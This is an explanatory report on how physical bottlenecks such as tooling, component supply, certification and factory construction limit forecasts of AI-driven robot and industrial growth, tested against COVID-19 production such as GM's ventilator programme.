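# Physical bottlenecks and forecasts of rapid AI-driven industrial growth: the evidence from COVID-19 production

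## What a physical bottleneck is, and why the pandemic is used as evidence

A physical bottleneck is the input or step that limits total output at a given moment, so that adding more of anything else raises output only a little. A bakery whose only oven is always full will not bake much more bread by hiring a second baker. The idea has become important in a disagreement about how fast factories, power stations and robots could multiply if machines run by artificial intelligence (AI) did all the work that people do now. Some of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments and firms tried to raise the output of ventilators, masks, vaccines and computer chips as fast as they could.

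Some forecasters expect an industrial explosion, a period of accelerating growth in which physical output would double every year or faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production without human labour. Factories could then make the machines that run them, and the economy could put most of its output into building more factories. Binder uses US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Output now takes a few decades to double. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, thinks that converted car factories could bring the number of robots in the world to a billion within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer.

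Others expect factories, materials and official approvals to hold growth far below that. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to get from the first fully capable humanoid robot to the hundred million or more cheap, repairable ones that an automated economy would need. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without people within ten years. The economist Charles Jones reasons from what he calls weak links. A firm must succeed at many tasks to produce anything, and failure at one, such as obtaining a part, can spoil the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". Neither Lee nor Jones rules out that machines will eventually do nearly all the work, and their doubts are mostly about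 how soon that will happen.

### An invented factory

Suppose a firm wants to make 1,000 medical pumps a week but owns only an empty field. Greenfield construction, which means building a new factory on an empty site, will take eight months. The firm also needs tooling, meaning the machines, moulds, dies and fixtures used to make the pumps, and orders it on the day construction starts. The supplier has nine months of earlier orders to fill and then needs three months to make the tooling. The build time, measured from when work on the tooling starts, is three months. The lead time, measured from order to delivery, is twelve months because it includes the wait in the supplier's queue.

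Once the building is finished and the tools have arrived, engineers spend two months on commissioning, which means testing and adjusting the equipment until it makes acceptable pumps at the planned rate. A regulator then spends two months on certification, the formal approval that a product or plant meets a required standard. Hiring and training staff takes three months and can happen at any time before commissioning.

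The firm can sell its first pump at the end of month 16. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps, sets that date. Here the chain is tooling (twelve months), commissioning (two) and certification (two). Construction is not on the critical path because the building is finished four months before the tools arrive.

| Change to the plan | First pump on sale |
|---|---|
| None | Month 16 |
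| Halve construction, from 8 months to 4 | Month 16 |
| Halve training, from 3 months to 1.5 | Month 16 |
| Halve commissioning or certification, from 2 months to 1 | Month 15 |
| Halve the tooling lead time, from 12 months to 6 | Month 12 |
| Halve both the tooling lead time and construction | Month 10 |

Halving the longest step on the critical path moves the date a lot, halving a short step on the path moves it a little, and halving a step off the path doesn't move it. A firm that paid for a second building crew would finish its building sooner, but its pumps would still arrive on the same day. In the table, cutting six months from the tooling lead time saves only four months, because the tools now arrive before the building is ready and construction has joined the critical path. Estimates of how much time AI could save easily go wrong here, because speeding up one step stops helping once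 another step sets the date.

The gap between build time and lead time can be much larger than in this example. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, one of the technical papers behind his article, Binder estimates that a factory needs three months to make a large power transformer, while buyers face a lead time of several years. He leaves the time spent in the queue out of his growth calculation, which is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but much less so for the first few years of a boom, when everybody is ordering from existing factories.

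Suppose instead that the firm already has a factory that makes garden pumps. Retooling, which means changing an existing factory or line to make a different product, saves the eight months of construction. But if the medical pump needs the same new machines from the same supplier, the first pump still goes on sale in month 16. If the old machines can make it with new moulds, and the moulds arrive in three months, the first pump goes on sale in month 7. The time saved by retooling therefore depends on how much of the old equipment the new product can use.

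These durations are invented, and real ones vary widely. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) that most factories take one to two years to build, that Tesla's Shanghai car plant took 168 days, and that lead times for equipment run from weeks to more than a year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière give six to ten months for converting an American assembly plant, compared with two years or more for greenfield construction in most Western countries.

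Once the pump factory is open, a bottleneck limits how many pumps it makes rather than when it can start. If the line can assemble 1,000 pumps a week but the motor supplier delivers only 600 motors, the firm makes 600 pumps. Motors are the bottleneck, and a second assembly line would not increase output. If the supplier later delivers 1,500 motors a week, the assembly line becomes the bottleneck, limiting output to 1,000 pumps.

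### Delaying growth, slowing it and capping it

A bottleneck can delay the start of growth, lower its rate or cap its level. These effects lead to very different futures, but people who argue about AI and growth often treat them as one. Suppose an industry's output is 100 today and would double every year without a bottleneck.

| | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
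| No obstacle | 400 | 1,600 | 102,400 |
| One-year delay, then doubling every year | 200 | 800 | 51,200 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 252 | 635 | 10,159 |
| Ceiling of 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

After two years, the delay looks like the worst of the three obstacles, and the ceiling has had no effect yet. After ten years, the ceiling is the worst and the delay is the least serious. The delayed industry is still exactly one year behind, which hardly matters by then, while the industry with a ceiling has not grown for eight years. Two or three years of data, such as we have from the pandemic, are therefore much better for detecting delays than ceilings, unless the ceiling is low.

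Monthly output figures can be used to distinguish a delay, a lower growth rate and a cap, given enough months. In a delay, output stays flat until a datable event, such as the arrival of a machine, and then grows as fast as it would have otherwise. With a lower growth rate, there is no flat stretch, but each doubling takes longer than in a similar industry without the obstacle. Under a cap, output levels off while buyers are still waiting and other inputs lie idle, and it rises again only after the supply of the scarce input does. A delay and a cap are hard to distinguish in the early months because output is flat in both. If order books show that more of the scarce input is coming and has a delivery date, the flat stretch is probably a delay.

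Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these effects to expect and how large it would be. Binder accepts that firms may take years to adopt the new machines, but argues that this would at worst postpone the explosion. In a model that Jones and his fellow economist Tonetti presented to Markus' Academy, a webinar series at Princeton University, AI may also bring explosive growth, but 75 years late. Both sides describe a delay, but they differ by decades about its length.

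Denain and Rivière, by contrast, calculate a ceiling on robot production. A humanoid robot needs reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes, one of the main types, each year, and the robot in their parts list uses six. If all of these gearboxes went into robots, manufacturers could make 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times as many as in 2025. They expect gearbox output to grow, which would raise the ceiling. A steadily rising ceiling has much the same effect as a lower growth rate, since robot makers can then expand only as fast as gearbox makers do.

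The ceiling on output depends heavily on how much work people must still do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 per cent. Binder considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. He argues that workers from all the other tasks could move into that one, and production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. The two calculations use different models, but both give a ceiling, and Binder's is so high that it might not limit growth for years.

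A wait lowers the rate of growth, rather than just delaying it, if it repeats. If the pump factory's 16-month wait happens only once, the firm loses 16 months. But if the factory makes equipment for further factories, and each of those must also wait 16 months before it can contribute, the wait slows every round of expansion.

### Why the years 2020 to 2022 are informative

In an ordinary year, slow growth in an industry's output is weak evidence about what is physically possible, because the cause may be low demand or a lack of credit. The pandemic made those explanations less likely for a few goods. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *How can we mass produce the supplies needed to fight COVID-19?* (2020) describes a worldwide shortage of items that the World Health Organization had listed as critical, and governments intervening without waiting for the market to respond. Japan subsidised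 mask production, China switched state-owned enterprises to making medical goods, and the United States gave ventilator contracts to car companies. INFORMS (2020) reported that the United States also used the Defense Production Act, a wartime law, to compel General Motors, General Electric and other manufacturers to produce medical supplies.

Nichola Lowe and Tara Vinodrai report in Metropolitics (2020) that the United States and Canada also temporarily relaxed production requirements, and to some extent product standards, so that outside firms could take part. Public bodies placed many of the orders, so contracts and delivery counts often record what a firm promised, what it delivered and when.

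None of these conditions held perfectly. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy noted in May 2020 that many firms were short of cash and unsure how long the demand would last. A firm that expects its orders to vanish within a year has little reason to buy a machine that takes twelve months to arrive, even if hospitals urgently need the product. Complex devices such as ventilators also still had to meet stringent standards. Some of the recorded delays were therefore financial or legal, so counting a delay as physical requires checking the individual case.

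The record is still useful because many products went through the same emergency at the same time, with very different results. Lowe and Vinodrai describe InkSmith, a Canadian start-up with ten employees that designed robotics kits for classrooms until a doctor asked it to make face shields. Its first design lacked regulatory approval and was too complicated to assemble quickly, so the company simplified it with the help of health workers, and local organisations helped to speed up approval. Within weeks production went from five shields to 50,000 a day. For ventilators, Julie Letwat, a health care lawyer, told Fortune (2020) that March that she expected an increase in production to take at least 90 days, even for a manufacturer with every part in hand. Demand was urgent for both products, so most of the difference must lie in what each one takes to make and approve. The face shield is a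 favourable case, though, because Lowe and Vinodrai gathered their examples, close to 130 by the end of May, from media reports, and reporters tend to write about firms that succeed.

Denain and Rivière rely mainly on the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, and treat the pandemic's demand shocks (sudden, large rises in what buyers want) as a more distant parallel. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, also uses a wartime example, Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing bombers at a rate of one an hour three years after the government asked for it. The Second World War shows what a whole economy can do over several years. The pandemic has the advantage of involving modern products, worldwide supply chains and present-day regulators, although people rather than AI systems directed the work. Jones himself cites pandemic supply chains as an example of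 weak links.

Four things repeatedly delayed production during the pandemic: tooling, materials, certification and coordination. Tooling slowed mask production, because manufacturers needed special machines to make the filter fabric, and it also slowed the car and aerospace firms that switched to making ventilators. Vaccine producers competed for scarce materials and shared components, and many industries ran short of computer chips. Hospitals could not use finished products until they were certified, and buyers rejected some ventilators and other goods from converted factories because they did not meet medical requirements. Coordination broke down when firms pursued competing designs, when buyers bid against one another for the same goods, and when governments stopped exports.

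## Forecasts of rapid robot and factory growth, and what they assume about building time

Four forecasts published between January 2025 and April 2026 estimate how fast the number of robots could grow, and all of them depend on how long it takes to build or convert a factory. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the number of robots would first double in about a year once machines can do all physical work. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which industrial zones in the United States and China make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Todd forecasts a billion robots a year within about five years, made in converted car factories. Denain and Rivière, who work with the research group Epoch AI, are much more cautious and think 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots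 a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

The forecasts also differ in who runs the factories. Forethought and *AI 2027* assume that AI systems do the planning and management, and Todd expects them to help. Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and managers throughout, so their numbers can be compared more directly with past experience.

### How long factories take to reproduce their own value

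Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One starts from physical capital, meaning factories, machines and other durable equipment. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment each year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. If it makes only half a billion, doubling takes two years. The formula is therefore:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value it produces in a year

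American manufacturers in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so the doubling time comes to 2.1 years. (Forethought prints these sums as billions, and its summary table has the ratio upside down, but the worked examples are right.)

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar treat this effect as small because determined builders have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. Their formula also ignores the cost of labour, very roughly half the cost of making equipment, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that. They suppose that AI management could then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

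The estimate of a year or less therefore depends on the gain from AI management. Without that gain, the estimate is about two years, not counting construction delays. The formula gives the time today's equipment would need to produce its own value if all the new equipment stood idle. If new machines started work immediately, growth would compound and the time would fall from 2.1 years to about 17 months. If they had to wait for a building, installation and commissioning, the reduction would be smaller. Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and transport from industries whose capital is not included in the $5.4 trillion, and those industries would have to grow too. Binder's yearly doubling comes from a model that covers every industry, but he expects the first doubling to take several years.

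The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought thinks five months is too short, for two reasons that both concern construction. The first is the cost of factories. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because the maker spreads the cost of the building and machines over perhaps ten years. For the number of robots to double in one year, their earnings would have to cover a whole new set of factories in that year, and the charge would rise tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, it would rise fivefold, which Davidson and Hadshar think the robots' earnings could cover.

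The formula gives the doubling time once we know what share of a robot's price goes to the factory. If the share is 30 per cent, the robot costs $70,000 plus $300,000 divided by the doubling time in years, and it earns this back in about 15 months. If the share is 50 per cent, it takes about 19 months. Paying for new factories thus triples or nearly quadruples the original five months, before allowing for the time it takes to build them.

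The second reason is the time it takes to build factories. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be very expensive, and perhaps impossible without better technology. Together, the two corrections raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then halve it, back to about a year or less, because they assume that half of what a robot costs today pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free. They give this method less weight than the first.

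Forethought is also inconsistent about its conclusion. The main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Over a decade, the number of robots would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year, but only about tenfold if it doubled every three years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. From such curves they infer that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The number of robots then grows 512-fold in a little over five years. If the first doubling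 takes three years instead, the same growth takes almost sixteen years.

This reasoning assumes that a robot that costs half as much can also reproduce in half the time. But if a new factory still takes eight months to build and commission, cheaper robots alone won't shorten that time. Forethought acknowledges a related problem, that factories or machines might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

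*AI 2027* offers a simpler estimate of how fast a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps the robotic economy could copy itself in less than a year too. This comparison is weak because much of a car's weight arrives at the factory as finished parts, made in other factories that would also need copying. A tonne of cars is also much easier to make than a tonne of the presses, moulds and robots that make cars. Both *AI 2027* and Forethought also compare robots with living things, such as insects that double their numbers in days or weeks. These comparisons concern how fast very advanced machines might eventually reproduce, so they are of little use for predicting growth in the first few years, when firms would be using today's factories.

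### Converting factories that already exist

Existing factories offer a faster start. In the version of *AI 2027* in which the United States and China keep racing, an American company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December 2027. During 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives red tape and an AI acts as central planner. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere build the factories, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity.

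The authors compare this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In their plan, converted factories make robots, the robots help build better factories, and those factories make better robots. They put the zones' doubling time at less than a year, because the zones can trade with the rest of the economy. If the zones had to supply themselves, it would be about a year. Early growth would therefore depend partly on how fast ordinary suppliers could deliver.

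A million robots a month is 12 million a year. The scenario includes a variety of robots, and how large an increase this would be depends on which kinds. If they were all humanoids, output would have to rise 750-fold in three years, with most of the increase in the last year, since the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 by Denain and Rivière's estimate. But the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

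Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, lists factory build times and regulations in Astral Codex Ten among the things that sceptics expect to stop AI from changing the economy quickly. In the scenario, though, superintelligent managers convert factories faster than people did in the 1940s.

The authors have revised their AI dates since April 2025, but they have not added a correction to the box explaining the robot doubling times. In a note added in November 2025, they said only that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work humans do, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Reaching that milestone earlier could start a robot boom sooner,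 but it would not shorten the time needed to convert a factory.

Their later work, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also assumes very fast growth, though it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its plan, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and limit robot production. Even so, its economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, according to a footnote that a reader quotes below the announcement. *A short summary of AI 2040* praises the plan but asks for a more detailed explanation of its robot forecasts.

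Todd calculates how many humanoid robots converted car factories could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that conversion would lose half of this capacity, leaving about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks car makers could reach that rate in perhaps less than five years, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing to tell him how feasible it is.

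One reader of Todd's article replied that people would still want cars, so not all the factories would convert. The reader also suggested a large adjustment because a robot has more motors and joints than a car. Weight does seem to be a poor guide to the work involved. Todd's figures imply that a factory could make about nine robots in place of each car, while Denain and Rivière's suggest about one.

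Denain and Rivière base their estimate on floor space instead of weight. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot. For humanoids, they start from RoboFab, a factory belonging to the robot maker Agility, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot. At that density, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's number. This estimate may still be too high, since RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, but RoboFab is an early factory and later ones may use their space much better.

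Denain and Rivière illustrate how long a conversion takes with Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. That is encouraging, but Ford was replacing one vehicle with another. A car maker that switched to humanoids would need a new product design, different suppliers and probably much new tooling, and its workers would be assembling a product new to them.

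Todd accepts that the expansion would probably take much longer if car factories turned out to be unsuitable. Production would have to grow from about 10,000 robots a year to a billion, which would take 17 years even if it doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past. Speeding up the 17 years by that much would shorten them to between two and nine.

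### How fast output grew after past demand shocks

To go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output must grow tenfold every year. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a demand shock forced manufacturers to expand, and output grew far more slowly in all of them. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year in each case, along with the increase and doubling time calculated from it.

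| Case | Growth factor before the shock | After | Increase | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times | 5 months |
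| Camera-piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by roughly 1.4 to 2.2, a range that includes the increases for planes, tanks and shells. Rubber production grew faster, but it started from almost nothing, and building the industry still took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

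To apply the range, they suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They expect manufacturers to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, with output doubling every nine months. Three years of faster growth would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Robot production could grow faster or slower than these cases suggest. A robot that can replace a worker might attract far more money than any product in the table, and that money could pay for ways around obstacles. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which a robot company can't do. Growth factors also don't show what would limit production, so Denain and Rivière made a second estimate based on factories and parts, which was lower.

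### New factories and Tesla Shanghai

The best example of fast greenfield construction is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder reports 168 days, which may be consistent, since 168 working days is nearly eight months. Denain and Rivière consider the plant one of the better guides to robot factories because assembling a humanoid resembles assembling a car. With huge demand and unlimited funding, they would expect a new factory to take six to nine months in China, where ten to twelve is usual. They expect two years or more in most Western countries.

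Shanghai is a favourable case for two reasons. Trial production starts well before a factory reaches its planned rate, so the eight months leave out part of commissioning. Tesla also already made the same car in California, so it knew which machines to order and which suppliers to use. A firm building its first large robot factory would have to work these things out before or during construction.

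A large expansion would also need many such factories at once. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Finding workers would probably not delay the expansion. They estimate that the plants would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, most of whom could train during construction.

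Lead times for machines are harder to judge. Tesla ordered equipment for only one plant, while its suppliers were also serving other customers. If 20 plants ordered similar equipment in the same month, lead times could be much longer. The Shanghai factory shows how quickly one plant can be built, but an industrial explosion would require many firms to build that quickly at the same time, and then to do it again.

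In the boom they imagine, Denain and Rivière expect much of 2028 to be spent building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. At the growth rates they took from past demand shocks, losing one year out of three would reduce the number of humanoids from 10 to 30 million to about 3 to 6 million. The delay would affect drones less. Ukrainian makers started in small workshops without conventional factories, and production still rose to more than 2 million drones a year.

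### Precision reducers and the parts behind them

The second obstacle is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Load-bearing joints such as the thighs use planetary reducers, elbows often use cycloidal ones, and wrists and fingers use compact strain wave gears. The supplies of planetary and cycloidal reducers each limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, so making more of only one kind would not raise the limit.

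The supply limits for other parts are not much higher. The next table lists Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids today's supply of each part could support. It also shows how much that supply would have to grow to make 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids per year from today's supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
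| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2 times |

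If suppliers doubled their output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, twice as many humanoids could be built. Tripling it would add few more, because the supply of strain wave reducers would limit production to a million. Suppliers would have to clear at least half a dozen successive bottlenecks before production reached 10 million. These ceilings assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply, which other buyers would resist. However, Denain and Rivière think they may have underestimated the supply of parts other than reducers, since manufacturers publish few figures. They don't expect shortages of cameras, batteries, bearings or wiring, which the world makes in enormous quantities.

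Denain and Rivière are also fairly optimistic about reducers. The tolerances are in micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than in computer chips, and the factories need no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already expanding quickly, helped by having suppliers, robot makers and customers close together. Existing plans should at least double world output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would allow 5 to 15 million.

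The robot's design could change these numbers a great deal. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if most makers copied this design, the industry could need three times as many reducers per robot. But a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse doesn't need such hands, and better software has already let simple grippers do precise work. Makers short of reducers could therefore build simpler robots, and Denain and Rivière expect they would have to for production to pass 15 million a year.

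The other forecasts need a much larger increase in reducers, or different robots. If *AI 2027*'s million robots a month were humanoids like those in Denain and Rivière's parts list, they would need about 24 times today's output of planetary reducers by the end of 2028. Todd's billion robots a year would need about 22 billion reducers of the three kinds, roughly 1,300 times current world output. Todd says another input could become a bottleneck, and gives a particular type of sensor as an example. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence would design better and cheaper robots, which might use fewer scarce parts, but someone would then have to make the tooling for the new designs.

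### The four forecasts compared

The forecasts measure different things, and two of them have no calendar date. The table makes them as comparable as possible.

| Forecast | Robots per year | When the expansion starts | Time to build or convert factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | No figure; the number of robots first doubles in about a year | When AI-directed robots can do all physical work; no date | Often more than a year for complex factories, less with great effort |
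| *AI 2027* | 12 million of various kinds by the end of 2028 | After superintelligence in December 2027 | Less than a year, implied by the dates in the story |
| Todd | About 1 billion within about five years | When robots can replace people in many physical jobs; no date | Conversion within the five years; about two years for a new Tesla-sized factory |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible | A demand shock at the end of 2027 | 6 to 9 months in China, 2 years or more in most Western countries; 6 to 10 months for conversion in the United States |

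The forecasters disagree less about how quickly a single factory could be built or converted than their totals suggest. None of the forecasts requires a car plant to be built in a few weeks during the first years, and even the fastest scenario allows about six months to convert one. They disagree more about whether thousands of factories and their suppliers could do this at the same time. Todd may even agree with Denain and Rivière about the early years. If production grew tenfold each year from Todd's starting point of 10,000, it would reach 10 million after three years, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible. Their forecasts differ mainly over the next two years, when Todd's requires another hundredfold increase.

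AI management accounts for some of the remaining gap. Denain and Rivière leave out both AI management and robots that build robots, which they expect to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Their range is a forecast of what people could do in a boom, so it would be unfair to use it as a limit on what superintelligence could do. But a superintelligent manager would still start with the same factories and suppliers, and pandemic production can show how those respond when everyone is in a hurry.

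### Four premises to test

The faster forecasts rest on premises that the record from 2020 to 2022 can test:

1. Existing factories can switch to a very different product within months. *AI 2027* and Todd both depend on this, and Forethought expects it to help in the early years. The relevant time runs from the decision to convert until the factory makes usable goods at the planned rate, since a first working unit may come much earlier. Conversions that kept most of the old machines should be counted separately from those that needed new ones.

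2. The supply of components rises when demand does. Denain and Rivière allow two to three years for a large increase in reducers, while *AI 2027* has room for about one. If suppliers of scarce pandemic goods expanded within months by running longer shifts and using idle machines, that would favour the faster forecast. It would count against it if they first had to wait for new machines from suppliers of their own.

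3. Governments waive the approvals that would slow production. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* have this advantage, although new medicines in the same story still pass through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. Todd expects that some institutions will demand better performance from robots than from people. Pandemic regulators did relax some rules, so it should be possible to see how much time this saved and whether the products worked.

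4. A central planner can remove the delays that arise when many firms and governments act separately. *AI 2027* gives this job to an AI, which nobody could have tested in 2020. But some pandemic programmes had a single powerful buyer and others had many competing ones. If the programmes with a single buyer waited just as long for machines and materials, better planning would have saved little time unless the planner had ordered earlier or found a substitute.

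## Converting existing factories: the ventilator programmes

Ventilators are the best pandemic test of whether existing factories can switch to a very different product within months. These machines push air and oxygen into the lungs of patients who can't breathe unaided. Many makers built at most a few hundred a month before 2020, and in March of that year governments wanted tens of thousands. Car and aerospace companies offered to help, and some were quick. General Motors (GM) delivered its first ventilators a month after its first contact with the company that designed them, and finished an order for 30,000 within six months.

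GM's ventilator programme had advantages that robot factories may lack. Its workers assembled the ventilators by hand, at new workstations in an idle building, and another firm was already selling the machine on which the design was based. The programme appears to be strong evidence for the faster forecasts, but the more these advantages mattered, the less the result applies to robot factories.

### General Motors and Ventec

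Ventec Life Systems is a small medical device company near Seattle. *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that Ventec's workers built ventilators from about 700 parts, at benches with hand tools. ASME puts the company's usual output at about a dozen ventilators a week, while Krisher (2020), in *How GM’s ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days*, gives 200 a month.

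The table covers the project from first contact to last delivery. The dates come from a timeline in the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *GM*, except the last, which General Motors (2020) announced.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | A coalition of chief executives suggests to Mary Barra, GM's head, that GM work with Ventec | 0 |
| 18 March | GM and Ventec hold their first call | 1 |
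| 20 March | GM starts looking for suppliers, and has one for every part within 72 hours | 3 |
| 25 March | Crews start preparing a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana | 8 |
| 8 April | The US government orders 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million | 22 |
| 17 April | Two hospitals and the federal emergency agency receive the first machines | 31 |
| 31 August | GM and Ventec deliver the 30,000th ventilator | 167 |

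GM and Ventec worked for three weeks without an order, so waiting for a contract doesn't seem to have delayed this project much. Michigan Public's *FEMA Hadn't Ordered Ventilators. Manufacturers Forged Ahead Anyway* reported that other manufacturers also started early.

GM's engineers and buyers flew to Seattle on 19 March and first tried to speed up Ventec's own production. A few days later, GM assigned more people to work out how it could make Ventec's ventilator itself. Some of Ventec's suppliers couldn't produce enough, so GM replaced them with its own. Twin City Die Castings, which normally makes car parts, started making a small piston for the ventilator's compressor.

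The companies had a supplier for every part but still could not always get the parts. They also simplified the product. Ventec's usual machine combined a ventilator with four other devices, including an oxygen concentrator and a suction pump, while the emergency model, the V+Pro, was only a ventilator. Dan Purvis, whose engineering firm Velentium supplied the test equipment, told Supply Chain Dive that when the team couldn't get a part, it asked what it could get and how to make that work.

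The Kokomo plant had made car electronics and was empty. GM simulated the assembly process on computers, which let crews install workstations while engineers were still checking the layout. Temporary workers then assembled the ventilators by hand. Many had never built one, and Purvis recalled that on the first day they finished one or two, or perhaps none.

Every ventilator also had to pass an automated test, so Velentium had to supply 141 test stands within five weeks. Purvis said he needed parts for the stands even more urgently than GM needed parts for the ventilators, because no ventilator could go down the line without the stands. GM often sent a chartered jet to collect a finished stand. The Defense Production Act also let the team move its orders ahead of other customers'. "We never waited in any line," Purvis said. GM's lead times were therefore probably much closer to build times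 than an ordinary buyer's would have been.

GM had hoped to make 10,000 ventilators a month from mid-April, but its delivery plan was slower. According to *GM Shifts to Production of Vital Medical Supplies with Ingenuity, Innovation* (2020), published by IndyCar, a racing series that uses GM engines, GM would ship just over 600 in April, almost half the order by the end of June and the rest by the end of August. That works out at about 7,000 a month in May and June. The plant averaged about 6,600 a month between the first delivery and the last.

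If GM kept to this plan, it probably took two to three months from first contact to reach a rate of about 7,000 a month. (GM's announcement gives 154 days for the whole order, counting from about 30 March. It also reports an 80-fold rise in Ventec's monthly output, but 80 times 200 would be 16,000 a month, so Ventec must have started from a lower figure or the comparison uses an unusually good month.)

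### What GM converted

GM contributed purchasing power, floor space, workers and people who knew how to organise mass production. Ventec contributed a design based on a product already in use, a list of parts, suppliers for many of them and a way to test the finished ventilators. Developing these from scratch would normally take years. Webster (2025), an official who helped run the UK's ventilator programme, said in a statement to the country's COVID-19 inquiry that one supplier needed more than four years to bring a new medical device to market. The month GM took does not include this development time because Ventec had already done that work.

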